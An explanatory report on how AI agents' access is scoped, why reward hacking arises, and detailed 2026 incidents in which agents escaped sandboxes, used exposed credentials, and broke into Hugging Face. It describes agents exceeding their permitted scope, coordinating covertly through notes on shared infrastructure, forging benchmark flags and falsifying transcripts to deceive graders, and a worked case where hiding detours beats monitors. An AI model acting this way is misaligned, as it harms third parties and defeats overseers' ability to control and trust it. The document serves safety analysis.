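# What AI agents can reach, how their reach is limited, and why reward leads them to unintended routes

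## What an AI agent can reach and what it is allowed to reach

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by operating other software. It runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and sends messages, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. Companies use agents to write code, answer support tickets and handle purchasing, and individuals use them to manage calendars and bookings. These tasks require access to real systems, and agents often have more access than the task needs. Deciding how much access to give a program and enforcing that limit are old problems in computer security, and agents make both harder.

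NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers often call that software the harness. A tool is any function the harness offers the model, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, a search engine, or a company's internal service.

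### How a model's output becomes an action

On its own, a language model can only produce text. The harness turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command to list the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model responds without a tool call.

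The model never touches a file or a server directly. Ordinary software carries out the actions it requests, and can block them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centers its review on this step. It says that the model only proposes an action, and the surrounding system must decide whether someone with the authority to do so has authorized it. The review includes reading as well as writing, since an agent that only reads can still collect information it should not have.

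Many harnesses run the agent's commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can access. A typical sandbox exposes a few folders and restricts or blocks network connections. It confines only what runs inside it, so some of an agent's tools may be sandboxed while others are not. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies to the built-in shell tool, but tools that the user adds from external servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

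A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The simplest kind is a fixed key, which works for anyone who has it. The service that receives the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from any other holder, as Surapani and colleagues point out. If a developer once saved such a key in a folder the agent can read, and the agent has a network route to the service, the agent can use whatever the key gives access to, even if nobody meant to connect the two.

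### Four sets

Whether an agent's limits are adequate depends on how four sets of actions compare. The sets contain actions on systems, rather than just systems, because allowing an agent to read a database is different from allowing it to delete the database.

- The needed set (N) holds what the task requires.
- The permitted set (P) holds what the operator allows for this task. This is the task's scope.
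- The reachable set (R) holds everything the agent can technically do, directly or through other systems.
- The used set (U) holds what the agent actually does during the run.

An AI agent can reach more than most access reviews examine. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a "domain" as the set of objects a user or program can access directly at a given moment. An agent can also reach objects indirectly, through other systems it can influence.

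Most problems come from a gap between two of these sets. Excess access is whatever lies in R but not in N, even if the agent never misuses it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five partners from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives two everyday examples: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

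An out-of-scope action is in U but not in P. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a small example: an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym's rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got what they had asked for, but they had not approved these actions and the assistant could not undo them.

What an agent uses (U) always lies inside what it can reach (R). If R lies inside what the agent is permitted to reach (P), the agent cannot take an out-of-scope action, however the model behaves. If R extends beyond P, some of the operator's limits exist only as instructions, and whether they hold depends on the model. The gap between R and P is probably the most useful thing to know about a deployment.

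Scope can also be too loose (P larger than N), in which case an agent may do something nobody wanted without breaking any rule. It is too tight when something in N is missing from P or R. The agent then cannot finish the task the way its operator intended, and it will either stop and report the obstacle or look for another way.

Some of these sets are easier to determine than others. Operators can write P down, though many never do. They can see U after a run if the harness kept a trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as the recorded instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and other artifacts of a run. N is partly a guess, since most tasks have more than one solution and each solution needs different things. Networks, accounts and stored keys determine R, but no single file lists it.

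### An example: repairing a failing test

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix one failing test, a small program that checks whether a piece of software works. The code is in a repository, which stores every version of the project. The company also runs a package source, a server from which its projects download shared libraries, and an issue tracker, where staff report faults. The test fails because the newest version of one shared library misreads dates. The company expects the agent to switch the project back to the previous version of that library.

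The agent searches the project folder and finds a token that a developer had saved there for publishing libraries. It fixes the fault in the library itself and uses the token to publish a new version, and the test then passes.

| Action | Needed | Permitted | Reachable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository: read files, write to a working copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repository: change the main version | no | no | yes | no |
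| Package source: download libraries | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Package source: publish a library | no | no | yes | yes |
| Issue tracker: read the fault report | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Issue tracker: close any issue | no | yes | yes | no |
| Stored publishing token: read and use | no | no | yes | yes |
| Customer database, through the build server | no | no | yes | no |

Publishing the library and using the token were out of scope. The run is a success if judged only by the test, and the correction may be a good one, but every other project in the company that uses the library will now receive a change that no person has reviewed.

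Nobody told the agent not to publish libraries, because the operator had not thought of the possibility. If anything not forbidden is permitted, the agent stayed in scope. It is safer to treat anything the operator has not permitted as out of scope, which is the principle behind every allowlist (a list of permitted actions, with everything else refused). But this convention alone would not have prevented the agent from publishing. The operator could have done that only by removing the token or revoking its permission to publish.

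The last row is an indirect path. The agent cannot connect to the customer database, but the company's build server can, and it automatically runs any code that appears in the working copy. Blocking the sandbox's network connections to the database would leave this path open, because the connection comes from the build server.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers' standard remedy for excess access is the principle of least privilege. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 statement that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In terms of the four sets, R should shrink until it equals N. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors. They added that fewer privileged programs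 would then interact, making unintentional or improper uses of a privilege less likely. Both reasons apply even without an attacker, which is one reason the principle suits agents so well.

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but a program can still apply authority it holds for good reason to the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

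According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and the administrators who installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra right for an unrelated purpose. Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the administrators would give it one for the statistics file, and the compiler would have to specify which one it was using.

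Agents are designed to act as deputies, with authority borrowed from users and operators. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

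### Why the principles are harder to apply to agents

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things. Its developer chooses the permissions, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs each one. An agent has no fixed program to analyze, because the model in effect writes a new one for every task. It also has no developer to set a permission policy, only a user who makes a request in plain language and may know nothing about security.

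In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting site, saying that the work is finished. Once the task is known, the least-privilege policy is easy to state. The agent may open that issue, write in its comment box, and touch nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The harness could wipe the agent's working memory and derive a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Or it could keep the memory and amend the old policy, but that memory contains text from the web page, some of which strangers may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the choice as an open research problem.

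Permissions are easier to set for conventional automation than for an AI agent. A company's nightly backup job has its own account, but it runs a stable program on known resources, so an administrator can fit its permissions to the job once. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent chooses among tools as it works. The request it starts from, such as "triage these tickets", states a goal but does not list operations that a machine could check. Ordinary permissions are too coarse to supply that detail. For example, permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the contents or the task.

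Some authority is also both necessary and dangerous. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs a key to upload finished software to one server. A yes-or-no access rule has to give the agent access to the key, but the operator wants the key to go to that server and be used for nothing else. Checking this requires tracking the key through the model, which nobody yet knows how to do precisely.

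People also give agents wide access because it tends to produce better results and because narrowing it for each task takes effort. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's advice to users: "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task." This asks users to apply least privilege by hand, though they are the people least likely to have been trained to do it. Researchers have built systems that enforce fine-grained policies on individual tool calls, but someone still has to write the policies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out a good deal of software work.

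Hardy's confused deputy was a compiler, which he could repair, at least in principle, by making it keep its two authorities apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be repaired this way because they have no built-in line between instructions and data. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that came from its operator or from a stranger's email. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and recommends fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. He favors reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing.

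That rule is aimed at hostile text, so it would not have stopped the agent in the library example, where every file came from colleagues and no one tricked the agent. While working on its task, the agent found a token that a developer had left for another purpose, and the token worked. NIST lists this kind of risk separately from attacks, because an uncompromised model may still do harm by satisfying the letter of its goal or by pursuing the wrong one.

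### Reward, in brief

Part of the reason is how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times in a training environment, which consists of the task, a set of tools and a program that gives each attempt a numerical score, called its reward. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make sequences of actions that received more reward more likely and those that received less reward less likely. For a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An attempt in which the agent goes back to the old library and one in which it publishes a new library with a borrowed token would then both receive 1, and training would reinforce both. Unless someone has written the limits into the scoring or built them into the environment, the reward does not depend on which systems the agent used along the way. This leaves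 room for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring without serving the purpose of the task.

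## Why reward leads agents off the intended route

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models could run shell commands. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing program that exploited a fault in its scoring by spinning in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course. It also cites an evolved circuit that was meant to generate its own radio signals but picked them up from nearby computers, which its designers had overlooked. AI agents exploit both faulty scoring and overlooked parts of their surroundings, often in the same run.

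### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two ways of valuing behavior. The true reward, V, measures what the designer wants, and the proxy, S, is the score that the training program actually computes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and S(π) and V(π) are the average totals that a policy π earns on the two measures. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

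S(π′) > S(π) and V(π′) < V(π)

so that switching from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the real result.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the score counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while leaving fewer rooms clean.

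That guarantee fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 and cleans one room. A robot that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 but cleans 1.9 rooms on average, so the worse robot gets the higher score. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may follow any randomized policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. This is because a policy's value is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. Unless one reward's sum never changes or the two sums always rise and fall together, some change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. Language models sample their output from probabilities, so their policies are randomized in this sense.

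Useful unhackable scores exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem behind this result lacks a condition and fails in a degenerate case, but the paper did not overturn the theorem's broader conclusion. The result is of little help in training an agent with a shell, because nobody could list all the policies such an agent might follow.

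The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It establishes that a harmful step exists, but training may never take that step. Hackability also doesn't show whether the trained policy will be harmful or beneficial, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a developer would worry about. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

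### A flawed score and an open path

An agent can take an unintended route because its score is flawed or because its environment leaves that route open. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, similarly distinguishes systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment.

A flawed score gives full marks for something other than the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, mentions a reward intended to encourage honesty. The model learned to earn it by piling on disclaimers and caveats, which required no extra access. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to the compression of many requirements into one number. Very different behaviors can then receive the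 same score, so a fabricated proof may score as well as a valid one.

An open environment lets the agent reach systems or actions outside its scope. The agent that published a shared library to repair one failing test had both an open environment and a flawed score, because the project folder contained a working token and the test could not detect where the repair had been made. Correcting either flaw would have kept training from reinforcing the use of the borrowed token. A better score changes what the model learns, but it does not stop a model that has already learned the habit. Blocking the route works whatever the model has learned, but only in the environment where someone has blocked it.

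The two causes overlap. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering with the scoring process if it measures the effects of tampering. By that standard, every open path is also a flaw in the score. In practice, scoring programs rarely measure those effects. Wang and colleagues treat exploitation of the environment as a separate category, which includes rewriting tests and misusing programming interfaces, and associate it mainly with agents that write code or use tools.

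### When a detour pays

Whether an agent gains by leaving the intended route depends largely on how difficult the task is and what happens to the agent when a monitor detects a violation. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The intended route succeeds in 2% of attempts, and an unintended route, or detour, succeeds in 10%. Without monitoring, the average reward is 0.10 for the detour and 0.02 for the intended route.

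Suppose a monitor detects a fraction d of all attempts at the detour, whether or not they would have succeeded. If detection only cancels the reward, the detour earns 0.10 × (1 − d), which stays above 0.02 until d reaches 80%. If the monitor detected three out of four attempts, the detour would still earn 0.025.

If detection also carries a penalty of one unit, the detour's expected reward is 0.10 × (1 − d) − d, which falls to that of the intended route at a detection rate of about 7%. In general, the break-even detection rate is (q − p) / (q + c), where p is the intended route's probability of success, q is the detour's, and c is the penalty. The table applies this formula to tasks of different difficulty, with the detour's probability of success fixed at 10%.

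| Intended route succeeds | Break-even detection rate, reward canceled | Break-even detection rate, reward canceled and one unit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | detour never pays | detour never pays |
| 8% | 20% | 2% |
| 2% | 80% | 7% |
| 0% | 100% | 9% |

The bottom row is an impossible task, so an honest attempt always gets a reward of 0. Without a penalty, a detected detour also gets 0, so the detour has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at any detection rate below 100%.

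The 7% figure generously assumes that the monitor can detect failed attempts at the detour as well as successful ones. Most attempts fail, so if the monitor examined only the runs that earned a reward, the break-even rate would rise from 7% to 40%. False alarms also weaken the deterrent. If the monitor wrongly flags and penalizes 5% of honest attempts, the intended route has a negative average reward, and the break-even rate rises to about 12%.

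A more serious objection to penalties is that they apply only to detours that are detected. Suppose the agent can take the detour openly or hide its traces. The open version succeeds 10% of the time and the monitor detects half the attempts, so with a one-unit penalty it earns −0.45 on average. The hidden version succeeds only 8% of the time, because hiding takes effort, but the monitor detects just 2% of the attempts. It earns about 0.06 on average, nearly three times as much as the intended route. Without the monitor, the open version would earn more than the hidden one, so here the penalty makes concealment worthwhile.

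Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In their main setting, the model wrote code and could cheat by overwriting the tests. It learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that passed more information to the model through the reward suppressed hacking more, but models evaded them more often. But in medical chat and biography writing, some of the improved monitors brought hacking back down to its rate before training. However, a low rate of detected hacking during training is weak evidence that hacking is rare if the monitor that measured it also supplied the penalty. When Anthropic added a monitor for sandbox escapes to its training environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the design to avoid giving the model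 an incentive to evade the monitor.

### How training reinforces a detour found by chance

The calculation might suggest an agent that weighs the odds before it acts. Training needs no such agent. In a typical setup it works like this:

1. The model makes many attempts at the same task, with some randomness in each. On a hard task, most of them fail.
2. In a few attempts the agent meets an obstacle and looks around its environment. One of these turns up a detour that works.
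3. The scoring program checks the final result and gives that attempt a 1.
4. The training algorithm makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely, and this covers the looking around as well as the detour.
5. The next batch of attempts comes from the altered model, so more of them take the detour.

In a simplified version of this process, each new model copies the mix of routes found among the previous model's successful attempts, with the success rates from the hard task above. A detour attempt is five times as likely to succeed as an honest one, so each round multiplies the odds of a detour by five. If 1% of attempts take the detour at first, the share grows to 5%, 20%, 56%, 86% and 97% over five rounds. Real training moves in smaller steps, and success rates change as the model improves, but detours still become more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*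 (2026) calls this amplification. An error that was rare in the original model becomes common because training keeps the outputs that scored well, even if nothing in the process explicitly represents the flaw.

On an impossible task, only detours can succeed, so a single one found by luck earns all the reward. When a task is easy enough that the intended route succeeds half the time, the odds of a detour fall by a factor of five each round, until the agent rarely takes one. This may partly explain another of Wong and Engels' findings, that including easier problems in training can reduce reward hacking.

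Step 4 also explains why the damage can spread beyond one faulty task. The reward for a particular detour also reinforces the general strategy behind it, "when a tool fails, see what else the environment allows", which is useful in many other tasks even if that detour is not.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. To find the source of the behavior, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and evaluation, including the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

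In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a weakness that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored, used this to get at the original program, and submitted an exact copy. Because the submission matched, it scored the same as a reconstruction would have, so the agent received its reward and training reinforced what it had done.

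In another task, the agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and make the post's "updated" time read a particular value. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment widely, discovered that its browser was running with full administrator rights, and used them to change the time from outside the site. The instruction was harmless, and the missing function was probably a mistake by whoever built the task. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that it cannot easily guarantee each one has an intended solution, because its runs are so large and because unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors are so common. Agents were especially prone to probe their surroundings when an expected tool or internet access was missing or broken.

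According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was mundane, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also increased over part of one run that contributed to the main model involved. Reinforcement would produce these increases, but without a controlled comparison, they could also reflect growing capability, since a more capable model will notice more openings. The two individual cases are stronger evidence on the mechanism because OpenAI could trace a reward to the unintended route in each.

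OpenAI trains its agents to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared infrastructure even when that tool was switched off, and other agents found the notes and replied. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing on data the agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit generalized from training with the official tool, where cooperation earns reward. If so, agents can learn a useful skill from a task with no flaws and still use it as an unintended route.

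### Hard tasks and long runs

The tests in the July incident came from *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent receives a demonstration that a vulnerability exists and must develop a working attack. Across many attempts, 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model that OpenAI tested. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised in a shared software server, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

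Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organization METR and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, reports that the benchmark's creators put the impossible share at about 30 to 40%, more than the 22% that no model had solved. The two figures may be compatible, because METR counts a task as impossible if the specified vulnerability cannot produce a working attack, while OpenAI's scoring did not check which vulnerability an agent had used. METR thinks impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat the scorer, even though they had clear instructions to use only the specified vulnerability.

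Long runs raised the risk further. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Part of this increase would occur even if the agent's tendencies never changed. Suppose an agent with no ordinary ideas left has a 1% chance of trying something out of bounds on each further attempt. The chance that it does so at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts and 87% after 200. OpenAI's account suggests that the agents' tendencies also shifted, since they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as a run went on. Difficulty also adds to the risk by lengthening runs, because an agent finishes an easy task early but uses its whole budget on an impossible one.

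Operators therefore can't predict much about an agent's behavior in a long run on hard tasks from a short trial on solvable ones. OpenAI describes models that rarely gave up on any task. Such persistence is usually praised, but it isn't necessarily an advantage when the task has no solution.

The agents also tried to conceal what they had done. According to METR, they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for rule violations, so they put considerable work into falsifying the transcripts. OpenAI had not installed such a scorer. Expecting a check did not keep the agents on the intended route, and it gave them a reason to hide the route they took.

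### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

OpenAI's records show what happened in training runs that also differed in many other ways. Anthropic tried to isolate the effect by experiment. It trained a large model, of the class it sells as Opus, on 80 real training environments that it knew were hackable. Anthropic's monitoring had caught a model hacking its reward in some of them during at least one earlier run, and the company's quality reviewers had found the others to be vulnerable.

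Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the Hugging Face incident and on another incident during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A separate language model simulated the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. In these scenarios, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and third-party systems. In one case, it attacked an outside company's infrastructure after describing it as real. The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, to give advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed to favor it, and to try repeatedly to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

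The first control was the same model before training on the 80 environments, which never carried out an unauthorized attack in the simulations. The second was a group of Anthropic's publicly available models, none of which misbehaved to the same degree as the experimental model. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because almost nothing differs except the extra training. But it doesn't show whether the hackable environments caused the change or whether a similar amount of training on sound environments would have caused some of it. The public models make the second explanation less likely because they had trained extensively on environments that Anthropic had at least partly vetted, though they also differ from the experimental model in other ways.

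The trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no opportunity to earn a high score by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task, and ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign of a problem. This fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behavior to what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker would look for whatever trick a new environment allowed, whereas a model that had only memorized 80 tricks would be harmless there. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

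Every environment in the experiment was hackable, and Anthropic presents the result as an illustration of training without its protections, so the experiment does not show that production models behave this way. In the spring of 2026, the company flagged just over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration. The experiment does not establish how much hackable training it takes to produce the effect. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of alignment problems, including those in its own incidents.

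Production models are not reliably safe either. In a later assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, Anthropic built a new simulation whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic also looked in its training for the origin of one contributing fault, a tendency to explain away evidence that a system was real. It found no single root cause, and the tendency had not grown during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking therefore plausibly contributes to such incidents but probably doesn't fully explain them.

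Yudelson and Ivanov found a milder effect in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models reliably learned to hack, and they also hacked in environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. But the training did not lead to egregious misalignment. Differences from Anthropic's models, environments or tests could explain the conflicting results. In both experiments, rewarded cheating generalized to more cheating. For someone setting an agent's limits, this matters more than the disagreement about misalignment, because an agent does not need broadly bad intentions to use a credential it was never meant to have.

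### Shortcuts that users want

Training agents never to take an unexpected route would make them less useful, because people often use agents precisely to find one. OpenAI makes this point about the most common kind of cheating it observed, which was looking up answers on public websites or in version history. A developer who asks an agent to repair a fault would be annoyed if it did not check the project's history for an earlier repair. But the same lookup defeats the purpose of a test meant to measure whether the agent can work out the repair alone. OpenAI says this makes the boundary between acceptable lookups and cheating difficult to draw during training.

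Dharna and colleagues go further and argue that the same optimization process produces both discoveries and exploits. Their best-known example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone where expert players are taught never to place one, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. The move helped win the game, and players have since studied such ideas. A training process that penalized every departure from normal practice would have prevented the move.

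But AlphaGo's move broke a convention without breaking any rule. The program could only place stones on legal points, so its designers could let it search freely. The agent that changed the time on a social media post was also inventive, but it used administrator rights that nobody had meant it to have. An operator can welcome surprising methods and still forbid unintended access, but only by specifying which systems the agent may use. Those limits can't be inferred from the score or from the action itself, since the same search through a project's history is good work in one task and cheating in another.

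## Unintended routes agents have taken

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their tests had acted on real systems outside their scope. The cases fall into six types by what took the agent out of scope: a shared supporting service, messages left by other agents, published answers, exposed credentials, real systems the agent treated as permitted, and conflicting instructions. Many cases combine several of these. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through four of them, in a sequence that began two months before the break-in.

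### A shared supporting service

Before the incident, OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, many of which had no direct connection to the internet. But an agent that writes software has to install packages, the ready-made pieces of code that other programs use. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, and had agents request packages there instead of from public sites. OpenAI did this to limit outbound access, the ability to open connections from a sandbox to systems outside it.

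The Artifactory service gave the agents an indirect path to the internet, because they could send it requests and it could fetch material from there. Many of the agents logged in with the same credential.

OpenAI traces the trouble to May 8, when it gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on several files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After trying alternatives for a long time, the agent attempted to make Artifactory connect to outside systems on its behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own. The credential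 they used to install packages also let them write files, so they did not need a security flaw to do this.

By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. On June 26, agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark found a previously unknown flaw that gave them administrator rights over the service. They kept control of it for more than a week, until the volume of their activity brought the service down on July 4.

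OpenAI took the compromised service offline, removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on July 7 with a fresh copy of Artifactory. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages on it. These agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes and the earlier internet route existed, so the model may have learned the behavior during training. On July 9, one of the agents gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then used yet another flaw to reach the internet through Artifactory.

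The block on direct connections worked, but the agent got around it through Artifactory, which connected to the outside for legitimate purposes and could be made to do so on the agent's behalf, much like Hardy's compiler. OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed particular flaws, but agents could still write to a service that other agents read and that had its own internet connection. According to METR, posting messages required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and JFrog had not designed Artifactory to prevent its users from communicating with each other.

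### Messages left by other agents

OpenAI meant the agents in its July tests to work alone. METR investigated the period from July 7 to 13 and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, and most of the 1,200 had received impossible tasks.

The main message board began when one agent concluded that its task could not be solved and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. An ExploitGym task ends when the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data that is supposed to prove it broke into the target program. METR found that within four hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they expected the scorer to check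 how they had obtained them, so they tried to make a false success look genuine. Hundreds of agents worked on swapping the target programs for easier ones, falsifying their own records or interfering with the scorer.

An agent with a large remaining budget coordinated much of this work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents recruited agents to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but would tell the others something about the scorer. Agreeing to this is odd for an agent that seeks only its own reward, but the recruits may have sacrificed little, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and in at least one case argued that the recruit had no score to lose. The agents' training in collaboration may also help explain why they agreed.

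Agents learned from each other's messages about discoveries they would not have made alone, and the messages also made them more willing to use those discoveries. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. Over 90% quickly joined the attack. They recognized that it was out of scope, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some may also have treated assignments from other agents as instructions, though no agent had the authority to change another's scope.

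The agents falsified some of the record of their own actions. METR found false tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. METR's analysis also has a weakness. Its three investigators had so much text to review that they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

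Agents can help other agents that run later. On July 19, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access to the service, then gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a test at AISI later that month, an agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found the instructions and reused both. An operator who isolates agents from one another during a run therefore also has to remove what they leave behind.

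### Published answers

Once OpenAI's agents could reach the internet, they looked for material about their own tests. OpenAI had told them to break into each target using one specified vulnerability and had warned that any other method would fail. On July 8, agents reached the public bug-tracking page of an open-source project and then began trying to fetch benchmark material from Hugging Face. The next morning, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It contained recordings of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked the others whether anyone had a login for the site.

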